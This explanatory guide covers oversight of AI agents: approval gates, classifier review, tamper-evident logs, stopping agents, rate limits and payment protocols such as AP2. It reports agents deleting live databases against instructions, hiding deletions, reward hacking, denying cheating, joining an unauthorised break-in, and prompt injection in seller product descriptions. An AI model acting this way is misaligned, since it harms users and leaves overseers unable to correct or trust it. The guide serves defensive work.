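An approver has to read a prompt and then recognise the problem. This gives a simple formula for the harmful actions that reach a prompt:

share caught = share of prompts read × share recognised when read

The recognition rates in the table below are rounded from Hossain and colleagues' experiment, on the assumption that their participants read every prompt. The reading rates are invented.

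| Prompts a day | What the prompt shows | Read | Recognised | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Short description | 20% | 45% | 9% |
| 200 | Consequences | 20% | 76% | 15% |
| 10 | Short description | 90% | 45% | 41% |
| 10 | Consequences | 90% | 76% | 68% |

Reducing the number of prompts also leaves people time for better ones. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, participants took a median of 33 seconds over the prompt that showed consequences and 16 seconds over the ordinary one. At 33 seconds each, ten prompts a day take under six minutes, while 200 take nearly two hours.

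In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent attaches a file built from the full invoice rows. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, so a prompt that shows only those gives the approver no reason to object. In an experiment, adding the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps to the prompt raised the refusal rate from 45.0% to 67.5%. Combining the same facts into one statement of the consequences raised it to 75.8%, but that further gain could be due to chance.

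Fewer prompts help only if harmful actions still trigger them. If the ten daily prompts cover 80% of harmful actions, the gate catches 0.8 × 68%, or about 55% of all harmful actions. If they cover only 10%, it catches about 7%, which is worse than prompting for everything.

People may also not read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group stopped only about 40% of the overreaching actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. The simple model would have predicted more careful reading, so attention must depend on more than the number of prompts.

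### Automated review

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that read-only tools and edits inside the project folder run without this review. The remaining calls go through a fast check that is biased towards blocking, and any call it flags goes to a slower check that reasons about what the user authorised. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, which makes it harder for the agent or a planted instruction to influence its decisions.

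In Anthropic's tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. The 83% catch rate mentioned earlier for overeager actions comes from only 52 real cases. Even if those were a random sample, the true rate could be between about 70% and 91%.

Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the commands planted for the 1,053 testers, while the testers refused 13.6%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped to only 89.6%, because testers refused just six of the commands that auto mode allowed. Those six were 5% of the commands auto mode missed, below the testers' overall rate, which suggests that people and auto mode tend to miss the same things.

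Auto mode does much worse when the user's request is vague. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test with 128 scenarios in which 81% of risky actions got through. Some never reached the classifier, but it also missed 70% of the risky actions it did check. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode, and in tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the share of synthetic attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

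Automated review suits an agent that makes hundreds of small tool calls an hour. It is less suited to checking the change of bank account, because the classifier wouldn't receive the supplier's email and couldn't phone the supplier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Plans, second approvers and delays

A person can approve a whole plan instead of each step. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a coding system whose users approved 82% of its plans, but cautions that approval doesn't show how carefully anyone read the plans. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong argument in a lower-level step.

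For the warehouse, "pay this week's invoices" would be a poor plan to approve. A list of 14 payments totalling €38,600, showing each payee and amount, would be much better if the harness then made only those payments. The list could put any supplier with a new account at the top.

Two people who check independently will catch more harmful requests than one person. If each catches 68%, at least one of them will catch about 90% (1 − 0.32²). The gain shrinks if both see the same misleading prompt, or if each assumes the other has checked. A firm can reduce this problem by giving them different jobs. For example, one could phone the supplier while the other compares the invoice with what arrived.

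The harness could also hold an action for a few hours and let anyone cancel it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts and staged execution because they also keep an action reversible for longer. However, a delayed action goes ahead if nobody looks, whereas an approval gate stops it. A delay is therefore useful for emails and small payments that would otherwise run at once, but it is a poor replacement for the gate on bank details.

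### An illusion of oversight?

The Frontier Model Forum calls human oversight a core safeguard but warns that prompts people click through may create an "illusion of oversight". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports of file damage it studied. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

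An ineffective approval gate can be worse than none if the firm relies on it and leaves out a payment limit. It can also shift the blame to the clerk who approved the action. This is one reason to follow the six agencies' advice and decide in advance who is accountable for the agent's mistakes. Attackers may also try to exploit approvers' fatigue. Kodathala and colleagues' own gate limits how many requests an agent can make, but flooding a simulated approver with requests still worked 45% to 60% of the time.

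These criticisms are most convincing for gates on routine actions, where people see many prompts and learn little from each, and less so for rare actions that the firm can't undo. If the warehouse makes 40 payments a week, six of them over €5,000, and a supplier changes banks once a month, the clerk will see six or seven requests a week about money. Each is worth five minutes of the clerk's time when €18,400 may be at stake.

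*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web pages in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they also paid less attention to the rest of the page.

The warehouse can make approval depend less on the clerk's attention by keeping the approve button inactive until the clerk records a call to the supplier's number on file. A clerk in a hurry could still skip the call, but would have to falsify the record. Even a 68% catch rate would let through about a third of the harmful requests, so the warehouse still needs its payment limits.

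None of these studies spent a year following a clerk who sees a handful of requests a week. The firm can test its own clerk by planting a false request about once a month, set up so that no money moves if the clerk approves it. Twelve tests a year are too few to measure the catch rate precisely, but two or three misses in a row would justify adding a second approver or lowering the limits.

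## Logging, stopping and recovering

When a wrong payment gets past the clerk and stays under the limits, the firm can still reduce its losses by noticing quickly and stopping the agent before it makes another. The firm then has to work out what happened and repair what it can. All of these steps require a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot alter.

### What to record for each action

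*Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) lists the evidence a security team should have about an agent. Most of it fits into six fields that the harness can fill in for every tool call.

| Field | Example from the warehouse | What it helps an investigator do |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Clerk K, task 88 | Separate the clerk's order from the agent's own initiative |
| Agent and version | Warehouse agent, version 12 | Find other actions by the same faulty version |
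| Inputs | Email 207, supplier record 17 | Trace a false fact to its source |
| Call | Set supplier 17's account to the one ending 4471 | See the exact arguments, not a summary of them |
| Policy decision | Policy version 9: ask; clerk K approved | Tell whether a rule or a person let the call through |
| Effect | Account ending 2098 replaced | Restore the old value |

Goli would also record the permissions the agent had when it acted, because a written policy of least privilege doesn't prove that the policy was enforced at the time.

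The harness should log each call before running it and log the result when it arrives. If the network fails while the bank is processing a payment, the log will contain a call with no result, and the firm will know which payment to ask the bank about.

If an agent could edit the log, it could hide its own mistakes, or an attacker's email could get it to hide the attack. Asking the agent what it did is no substitute for the log. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that five leading models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks set by the UK AI Security Institute, and that most would not admit it when asked. The log can include the agent's explanation, but only as an unverified claim.

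The harness can send its entries to a separate log service that accepts new ones and has no function for changing or deleting old ones. The service can also chain the entries with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. Each fingerprint covers the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone alters entry 44, its fingerprint and every later one no longer match. An intruder who controls the log service could recompute all the fingerprints, so the firm should copy the latest one to another system every day.

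### Tracing the €18,400

Suppose the packaging supplier phones on Thursday to ask why nobody has paid its invoice. The firm finds these entries from Monday:

```
09:12  email 207 arrives, sender "packaging supplier"       trust 1
09:25  clerk K: "update supplier details"                   task 88
09:26  CALL    update_supplier_record(supplier 17, account ...4471)
       agent   warehouse v12
       inputs  email 207, supplier record 17
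       policy  v9: ASK
09:31  clerk K approves, enters "phone check done"
09:31  RESULT  account ...2098 replaced with ...4471

11:02  clerk M: "pay this week's invoices"                  task 91
11:03  CALL    pay_invoice(supplier 17, €18,400)
       agent   warehouse v12
       inputs  invoice in email 207, supplier record 17
       policy  v9: ASK
11:05  clerk M approves
11:05  RESULT  bank accepts transfer to ...4471
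```

The payment looks normal on its own. Clerk M asked for it, the invoice was genuine, and the account matched the supplier record. So an investigator has to work backwards from the account number. The number came from email 207 and entered the record at 09:31. Clerk K approved the change after a phone check.

The firm's phone system has no record of a call to the supplier's usual number that morning. Clerk K explains that he rang the number at the bottom of the email, and that the person who answered confirmed the change. The agent and the policy both worked as the firm intended, so retraining the model would not prevent a repeat. The firm would do better to have the approval app dial the number on file.

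The investigator can then search for every other call that used email 207 and every other payment to the account ending 4471. The search may reveal a second supplier whose details changed in the same week.

The inputs field lists what the agent had in its context, which might include 30 emails, but doesn't show which of them influenced the call. Provenance labels on the arguments narrow down the source of a value such as an account number, but they help less when the agent has acted on a general impression from several messages.

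### Monitoring without an attacker in mind

A monitor reads the log as the harness writes it, and alerts someone or blocks the next call. At the warehouse, one rule could hold any payment to a supplier whose account had changed in the past week until a second person had phoned the supplier. This would have held the 11:03 payment. Other rules could look for a run of payments just below €5,000, or for an agent that is refused and then tries other routes to the same result. Goli thinks someone should always be able to see when an agent does this.

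The firm can also compare the bank's list of payments with the log every hour. A payment with no log entry means something reached the payment service without going through the harness.

Monitoring is worth having even if nobody ever attacks the warehouse, because agents can cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests launched in December 2026, includes a test for reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that appears to complete the task without properly doing it. The tracker gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

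In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report this. A warehouse agent might similarly clear a backlog of unmatched invoices by marking them as duplicates.

The choice of model matters, since the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent doing 40 tasks a day would cheat about once every three days. But the rates are harder to apply to a particular firm, because Gray Swan designed its scenarios to measure cheating, and routine invoices may offer fewer shortcuts.

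Telling an agent not to cheat reduces cheating, but not enough to replace monitoring. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. The strictest warning cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating. A warning made four models cheat more often. The models also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own infrastructure, so monitoring only web searches would have overstated the improvement.

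Strong isolation can make an agent harder to monitor. Many firms run security software that monitors each computer for suspicious programs. When companies tried Claude Cowork, their security teams found that this software could not detect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators export the event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

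The warehouse's harness can log every tool call, but not what a malicious attachment does inside the sandbox. The firm deletes the sandbox after each batch, along with any evidence in it. The harness could save a copy of the sandbox whenever a batch triggers an alert.

Large developers have too many records for people to read. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation group METR, told Congress that these developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models in tests (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). US agencies advise against relying on AI monitors alone. The warehouse has only a few hundred calls a day, so it can use simple rules for most of the monitoring and have a person review the alerts.

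### Stopping the agent

A stop button that only ends the model's process may leave payments queued and other agents running. Stopping everything takes five steps.

1. Halt new actions. The harness checks a switch before every tool call and refuses all calls while it is off. The switch must also cover scheduled jobs, or the agent will start again at midnight.

2. Revoke credentials. This stops any call that bypasses the harness. In Claude Cowork, each session has its own token, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's. With a similar arrangement, the warehouse's clerks could keep working while the agent was off. Some services go on accepting a token until it expires, which is another reason to give the agent tokens that last only ten minutes.

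3. End delegated work. The agent may have passed tasks to other agents, with their own credentials. Before the Hugging Face break-in, roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, according to an investigation Goli cites, and about 700 of them went on to take part in the attack. Stopping one agent would have made little difference.

4. Put machines and transactions in a safe state. The robot needs its own way of stopping, which must not depend on the agent. The firm cancels payments still in its queue and asks the bank about any that have no recorded result. It shouldn't simply send those again, because the first attempt may have gone through.

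5. Preserve evidence. The firm copies the log, the agent's context and memory, the sandbox and the policy version before anyone repairs or deletes them.

The third step should include the notes that agents share. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, many of which could see a record of their teammates' work. When an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had only seen an empty record. Restarting the warehouse's agents with the same shared notes and context may therefore bring the problem back. Vaid's agents were trying to pass automated checks rather than pay invoices, so the size of the effect in a warehouse could be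 quite different.

The firm should decide beforehand who can stop the agent and who can restart it. A sensible arrangement lets any clerk stop it but requires a manager to restart it, because an unnecessary stop causes some delay, while a premature restart can repeat the loss.

A complete stop may also halt deliveries. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends listing all of an agent's keys, accounts and delegation tokens in advance, and working out which parts the firm can isolate without breaking production. The warehouse might be able to switch off payments and supplier updates while leaving stock lookups on.

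### Rate limits give people time

A stop only prevents later harm, so its value depends on how much the agent can do before someone uses it. In simple terms:

further loss ≤ maximum loss per hour × hours until the stop takes effect

Under the limits described earlier, the agent can spend the full €50,000 daily limit within a minute without approval. A monitor that takes half an hour to raise the alarm would then be too late to prevent any of that day's losses. If the payment service also limits unapproved payments to €10,000 in any 60 minutes, the same delay costs at most €10,000.

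The hourly limit works even if the monitor detects nothing. However, it delays large batches of legitimate invoices unless a clerk approves them. The firm can set similar limits on outgoing emails, changes to records and deletions.

### Two deleted databases

One well-known incident with a coding agent shows why recovery has to be separate from the agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, even though he had told it not to make any more changes. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

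In April 2026, Jer Crane, founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, reported that an agent in the code editor Cursor had deleted the company's live database. The agent had found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. Its single call to Railway, the hosting company, also deleted the backups, because Railway kept them in the same storage volume as the data. Railway later recovered the data.

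The warehouse should therefore keep its backups in a separate account, and no credential the agent can obtain should allow it to delete them. A delay of a few days before any deletion becomes final would give staff time to reverse it. The firm should also practise restoring a backup, since Lemkin's agent was wrong about whether his backup would work.

There are other cases like these. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, including 622 of destructive actions. It rates 121 of the 3,607 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. A language model sorted the reports, and nobody has verified the events. Nobody knows how common such cases are, because there is no count of the agents that ran without trouble.

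Restoring a backup can also restore the problem. If the warehouse restores Wednesday's backup after discovering the fraud on Thursday, the supplier record will still hold the false account number. Sunday night's backup is clean but lacks three days of legitimate changes. The firm can restore it and then reapply later changes from the log, leaving out everything that came from email 207. It should reapply only database entries, because repeating the logged payments would pay everyone twice. It should also restore the agent's memory in the same way, in case the agent saved a note about the new account.

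### The October 2026 practices

In October 2026, after the summer's containment failures at AI companies, three US agencies published advice on incidents of this kind. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. It has ten voluntary practices:

| Stage | Practices |
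|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; trained and ready staff |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | Collecting evidence; shutting down unwanted activity |
| Recover | Verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes |
| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying government; informing the public |

The agencies' guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to firms that deploy such agents. A small firm can easily do some of the preparation, such as running drills and building a way to stop an agent quickly. The agencies also tell operators to expect that agents will often find and exploit badly configured security. Johnson notes that the agencies want executives to take part in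 decisions to pause or restart a project.

The agencies list evidence before shutdown, the reverse of the order above. The difference matters little if the harness logs continuously, because most of the evidence already exists when the alarm goes off. A firm that is losing money should halt the agent first.

The practices define a control incident as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take and that breaks the operator's limits. Unauthorised payments and machine movements can qualify. Actions that result from prompt injection do not, because the agencies count an attacker's text as an instruction. The invoice agent's attempt to renew a subscription would fit the definition fairly well, while an action triggered by a hidden command in a supplier's email would be an ordinary cybersecurity matter. The warehouse needs one stop procedure for both cases, since nobody will know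 the cause when the first alert arrives.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the advice leaves victims "dangerously exposed". One of the agencies' practices does cover coordination with affected parties, and another includes a channel through which they can report incidents. But the advice is voluntary and addresses the organisations that run the agents, so it gives affected parties no right to be told about an incident. In one case Goli describes, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, and the agency concerned received no notice until 10 September.

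A reporting channel protects the operator too. In the warehouse example, it was the supplier's phone call that revealed the fraud.

### How little anyone has timed

The measures in this section reduce harm to very different degrees.

| Measure | Can it limit harm? | Can it explain harm afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Only if someone acts on it in time, or uses it to undo a change | Yes |
| Live monitoring | Yes, if it blocks the call or someone responds to the alert | Partly |
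| Rate limit | Yes, even if nobody notices the problem | No |
| Stop and revocation | Only harm that has not yet happened | No |
| Backups | Lost or altered data, but not leaks or payments | Partly, by showing the earlier state |

Even detailed logs don't, on their own, prevent or reverse losses. A firm that can do only a little work at first should set up the rate limit and the separate backups before building a more elaborate log.

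Few organisations have published how long detection and stopping take. The figures Goli gives for three incidents in 2026 measure three different intervals.

| Incident | Interval | Time |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute test | From detection to containment | Within an hour |
| Hugging Face break-in | From Hugging Face's public disclosure to OpenAI linking its agents to it | 4 days |
| Australian government portal | From access to notification | 84 days |

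None of them shows how long a typical firm would take, and such a table can't include incidents that nobody has detected. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists areas that still need work, including monitoring, evidence collection and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users.

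The warehouse can run a drill to measure how long its staff take to notice and stop false payments. A manager triggers a series of small ones in a test copy of the payment service without warning the clerks. She records when the first payment is sent, when someone notices, when that person presses stop and when the last payment is sent. If the last payment is sent 40 minutes after the first, she can multiply that time by the hourly spending limit and decide whether the firm could bear the loss.

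## Controls on agents that spend money

Stopping an agent prevents further payments, but money it has already sent may be unrecoverable. An instant transfer reaches the recipient's account within seconds, and a recall works only if the money is still there.

Payments also give sellers a motive to influence the agent, and they can do so easily because they write the invoices and product pages it reads. Much of that influence is ordinary advertising, which a filter for planted instructions wouldn't catch. If a purchase turns out badly, the buyer, the seller and their banks may disagree about whether anyone authorised it.

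Agents that buy things have quickly become common. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that 10 million people in the US downloaded Muse, Meta's personal agent, within 40 days. Meta said in October that shopping was Muse's most common use and that purchases averaged over $200. OpenAI's Dots, which can also make purchases, became available on 2 December to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026).

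### A purchase under AP2

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 so that merchants and payment firms could check what a user had allowed an agent to buy. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is away. AP2 uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what someone has approved. Anyone with the signer's public key can check who signed a mandate and whether it has changed since.

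Suppose a clerk asks the warehouse agent to buy packing tape for up to €300 from any of three shops, then goes home. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase goes like this:

1. The clerk signs the limits. A trusted screen, which must not use a language model, shows her two "open" mandates. One describes the goods, and the other sets the maximum price and the permitted shops. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
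2. The merchant signs the cart. The agent chooses some tape, and the shop returns a signed list of the items and prices.
3. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that cart, one for the goods and one for the payment. Each contains a hash of the merchant's signed cart, so the mandates won't match any other cart.
4. The credential provider, which supplies the clerk's card details, checks the signatures and compares the payment with her limits. The card network may check them too. If everything fits, the provider issues a credential for the payment.
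5. The merchant checks that the cart is the one it signed and is within the clerk's limits. Its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this cart.
6. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

If the clerk stays at her screen, she approves the finished cart and its payment directly. In that case, an ordinary online checkout would often work as well.

All the checks must run in ordinary code, even at a company that uses a language model for other parts of the sale. AP2's design does not rely on preventing prompt injection, and its *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every agent as a potential attacker. The protection comes mainly from the limits the user signs, which in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include permitted payees, a range for the amount and a total budget.

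However, a developer can leave these limits out. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) found that one of the two sample agents released with version 0.2 sets none. The user approves each cart in person, but nothing else limits the payee or the price, because the software finds no violations when the list of limits is empty.

Repeated purchases are harder to control. The specification forbids an agent from presenting its open mandates again unless the previous attempt was rejected, but a misled agent might do it anyway. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes it a security requirement that the companies checking the mandates reject reused ones and enforce any total budget themselves. That requires someone to keep count across every merchant the agent buys from.

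Card payments don't routinely carry information about what the consumer has authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, which is owned by American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa, sets technical standards for card payments. In September, EMVCo (2026) published a draft framework for shared "Intent Services", where the companies involved in a payment could look up what the consumer had authorised.

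### Other payment schemes

AP2 is one of several schemes, and they do different jobs.

| Scheme | What it adds to a purchase | What limits the spending | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2, version 0.2 | Signed mandates | Any limits the user signs | FIDO Alliance, after a donation from Google |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol, version of 17 April 2026 | A one-time payment token | A maximum amount and an expiry time | OpenAI, Stripe and Meta |
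| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | A signed message that identifies the agent to the merchant | Nothing in the message itself | Visa |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | A card token tied to a particular agent | Rules the cardholder has agreed to | Mastercard |
| x402 | A payment attached to a web request, usually in a digital currency pegged to the dollar | The balance of the agent's wallet, or a limit in the wallet's software | Coinbase created it |

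The Agentic Commerce Protocol is simpler than AP2. As OpenAI's *Key concepts* explains, the buyer chooses a product in ChatGPT, and OpenAI sends the merchant's payment company a request with a maximum charge and an expiry time. The payment company returns a token, which OpenAI passes to the merchant. If the merchant's systems leak the token, a thief can't use it for a second purchase or a larger one. But OpenAI sets the limit based on what the buyer selected on screen, whereas under AP2 the buyer can sign the limit and other companies can check the signature.

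This protocol was built for ChatGPT's Instant Checkout but has outlasted it. Eco's *ACP Agentic Commerce Protocol Explained* reports that OpenAI retired Instant Checkout in March 2026, after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had adopted it. The version of the protocol in the table came out a month later, and xpay's *ACP — Agentic Commerce Protocol* lists Meta as a maintainer alongside OpenAI and Stripe.

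Visa's protocol helps a shop tell a recognised shopping agent from an unknown bot, but it doesn't show that the agent has chosen the right product. Mastercard has a separate standard, Verifiable Intent, for recording what the user authorised. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* explains that this is needed because a person who taps a card clearly wants to pay, while an agent may be acting on instructions that are days old.

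With x402, a website responds to an agent's request with a price, and the agent signs a payment with its wallet and repeats the request. This is convenient for buying a single page of data for a few cents. But transfers in digital currency are usually final, so the wallet should hold only what the owner can afford to lose.

A firm has little reason to commit to one scheme yet. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, says it is now developing AP2 in a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports a separate effort to make the schemes work together.

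None of them would have stopped the €18,400 invoice fraud, because the warehouse pays that supplier by bank transfer and a clerk approved the false account number. A signed mandate would only have recorded the clerk's approval.

### What a signature proves

An AP2 signature shows that someone with the clerk's key agreed to certain terms. If she approved the finished cart, those terms are the specific items and their price. If she signed only the limits, she agreed to spend up to €300 on tape at one of three shops, and her agent then chose a purchase within those limits.

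Valid signatures don't show that the agent chose well. Suppose a shop sells suitable tape for €180, but a false claim on its website persuades a clerk's agent to buy a different tape for €290. The clerk's and merchant's signatures are both valid and the price is within the spending limit, but the clerk has overpaid by €110.

Aviv and colleagues conclude that valid signatures alone don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted, because an attacker can influence the agent before anyone signs. They list 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. The ratings assume the operator has added no protections, and they measure severity rather than how often attacks happen. Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because they found no complete public deployment of AP2.

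### Sellers that persuade the agent

Several experiments have measured how easily sellers can influence a buying agent. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), customers' agents bought from businesses' agents in a simulated market. Even without an attack, the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over product quality. A buyer can reduce the problem by having the harness collect several offers before showing any to the model.

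In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested an AP2-style agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. When a seller's product description contained hidden instructions, the agent ranked that product first in all 10 trials, compared with none of 10 without the instructions. In another test, a malicious user got the agent to reveal someone else's account data in 2 of 10 trials. With so few trials, the true rate for the second attack could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

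Louck and colleagues ran a much larger test on unmodified AP2 sample agents, using the inexpensive Gemini models those samples specify. Text from a malicious seller got the agent to look up another user's payment methods in 90% of 50 trials and to build a false cart in 56% of 50. These rates come from the last of three rounds in which the researchers improved the text's wording, up from 32% and 14% in the first. Google has accepted the payment-method leak as a bug of moderate severity.

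False claims about the products were harder to defend against than instructions. With one of the Gemini models, a false claim led the agent to recommend a more expensive product in 73.3% of 90 trials, the highest rate among 17 Google models. The lowest rate was 23.3%, and two of the Pro models were above 60%. The rate was 41.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Claude Opus 5, which often checked the claim with the seller or suggested another product. Louck and colleagues think developers could train other models to do the same.

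The researchers also tried false claims on Google's consumer assistant. When the assistant read the claim on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in 42 of 48 trials, compared with none of 12 when the page did not include the claim. When the researchers pasted the most effective claim into the chat instead, the assistant rejected it all eight times. The samples are small, but they suggest that the assistant is better protected against false claims in the chat than against those on websites.

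Simple limits worked well against some of these attacks. Louck and colleagues checked the harmful outcomes they had recorded from 27 models against AP2's payee list and a spending limit equal to the price of the requested product.

| Harmful outcome | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment sent to a different payee | 634 | The payee list blocked all of them |
| Inflated price | 534 | The spending limit blocked all of them |
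| Unwanted extra item, with no change to the total | 597 | The spending limit blocked none |
| More expensive product | 567 | The spending limit blocked all of them, but a looser one might not |

Payee lists and spending limits worked even after the model had been fooled, which is good evidence for using them. However, the researchers applied these controls to past results and didn't test how many legitimate purchases the same settings would block.

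The unwanted extras need another check. Louck and colleagues propose software that saves each product and price as the seller displays it, then compares the final cart with that record. It refuses any item the seller never displayed, any changed price and any total that doesn't add up. Together with separate checks on the payee and the mandates, this comparison blocked all seven types of false cart in their tests and no legitimate carts. The comparison is simple, so the warehouse's harness could make it for online purchases without using AP2.

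It can't detect a bad choice between two products displayed at their real prices. It accepted all 68 carts in which a false claim had led the agent to choose the more expensive product. An additional rule for these cases asks the user to confirm any purchase that costs more than the cheapest suitable product. The rule flagged all 68 carts, but this result was guaranteed because every promoted product cost more.

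The confirmation rule also interrupts people who want the better product. It triggered a confirmation request for all 16 legitimate purchases where the user had set no budget, and for none of the 8 where the user had set one. Setting a budget therefore saves time, but a generous budget may let a seller steer the agent to a more expensive product without anyone being asked to confirm the purchase.

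### A simpler minimum for the warehouse

The warehouse can get most of the protection it needs from limits that its bank and its payment service enforce outside the harness.

| Control | Setting for the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Separate account | €60,000 moved in each Monday, with no overdraft and no automatic top-up |
| Caps | €20,000 per payment and €50,000 a day |
| Approved payees | Suppliers in the verified records |
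| Changed bank details | A phone call to the number on file, and a check by the bank that the name matches the account |
| Duplicate protection | One payment per invoice |
| Confirmation | A person approves once a supplier's payments for the day pass €5,000 |

The separate account protects the rest of the firm's €400,000 even if every other limit fails. For online shopping, a prepaid or virtual card with a low limit gives the same protection.

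One entry on a payee list can cover many sellers. Aviv and colleagues point out that a marketplace can appear as a single merchant while other companies supply the goods and set the prices. If the warehouse approves the marketplace, its agent can buy from every seller there. The warehouse could instead approve particular sellers if the marketplace identifies them in the payment request.

Since October 2025, the EU's Instant Payments Regulation has required banks in the euro area to offer a check of the payee's name against the account number, which can help when account details change. The harness should hold any payment where the name and number don't match. A match doesn't prove that the new details are genuine, because a fraudster can open an account in a similar name, so the firm still needs the phone call. Businesses that send payments in batches can opt out of the bank's check, but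 a firm that lets an agent pay its invoices has good reason to keep it.

Duplicate payments don't require an attacker, because an agent that gets no reply from the bank may send the same payment again. To prevent this, the harness gives each payment a unique key made from the supplier's ID and the invoice number:

```
supplier 17, invoice 2207   ->   key 17-2207

first request, key 17-2207    pay €18,400 and save the result
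second request, key 17-2207   return the saved result, pay nothing
```

The payment service has to store the key used to detect duplicate payments, because two copies of the agent might handle the same invoice at the same moment. The harness should create the key, since a model might make up a new one when it retries. The harness should also put invoice numbers into a standard form, or "INV-2207" and "2207" will count as two invoices. If a supplier bills the same delivery twice under different numbers, the keys won't match, but checking the balance left on the purchase order should catch the problem.

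The €5,000 confirmation rule in the table applies to a supplier's total for the day. If it applied to each payment separately, the agent could pay the €18,400 in four parts without asking anyone.

### The most the firm can lose

If the payment service enforces a daily cap, the firm can calculate its worst case:

loss ≤ daily cap × number of calendar days until revocation

The count includes every calendar day on which the agent could pay, even if only for a few minutes. Suppose false payments begin at 17:00 on Friday and the firm revokes the agent's access at 09:00 on Monday. That is less than three full days but covers four calendar days, so the firm could lose up to 4 × €50,000 = €200,000.

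A cap that resets at midnight also lets an attacker spend two days' allowance within minutes. Payments made between 23:50 and 00:10 could total €100,000. If the bank can instead limit the total over any 24 hours, the most an attacker could spend falls to €50,000 in those 20 minutes and €150,000 over the weekend.

The separate account lowers the limit further. If it holds €60,000 on Friday and receives no transfers before the agent is stopped, the firm can lose at most €60,000 from either incident.

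The formula depends on several conditions that are easy to miss:

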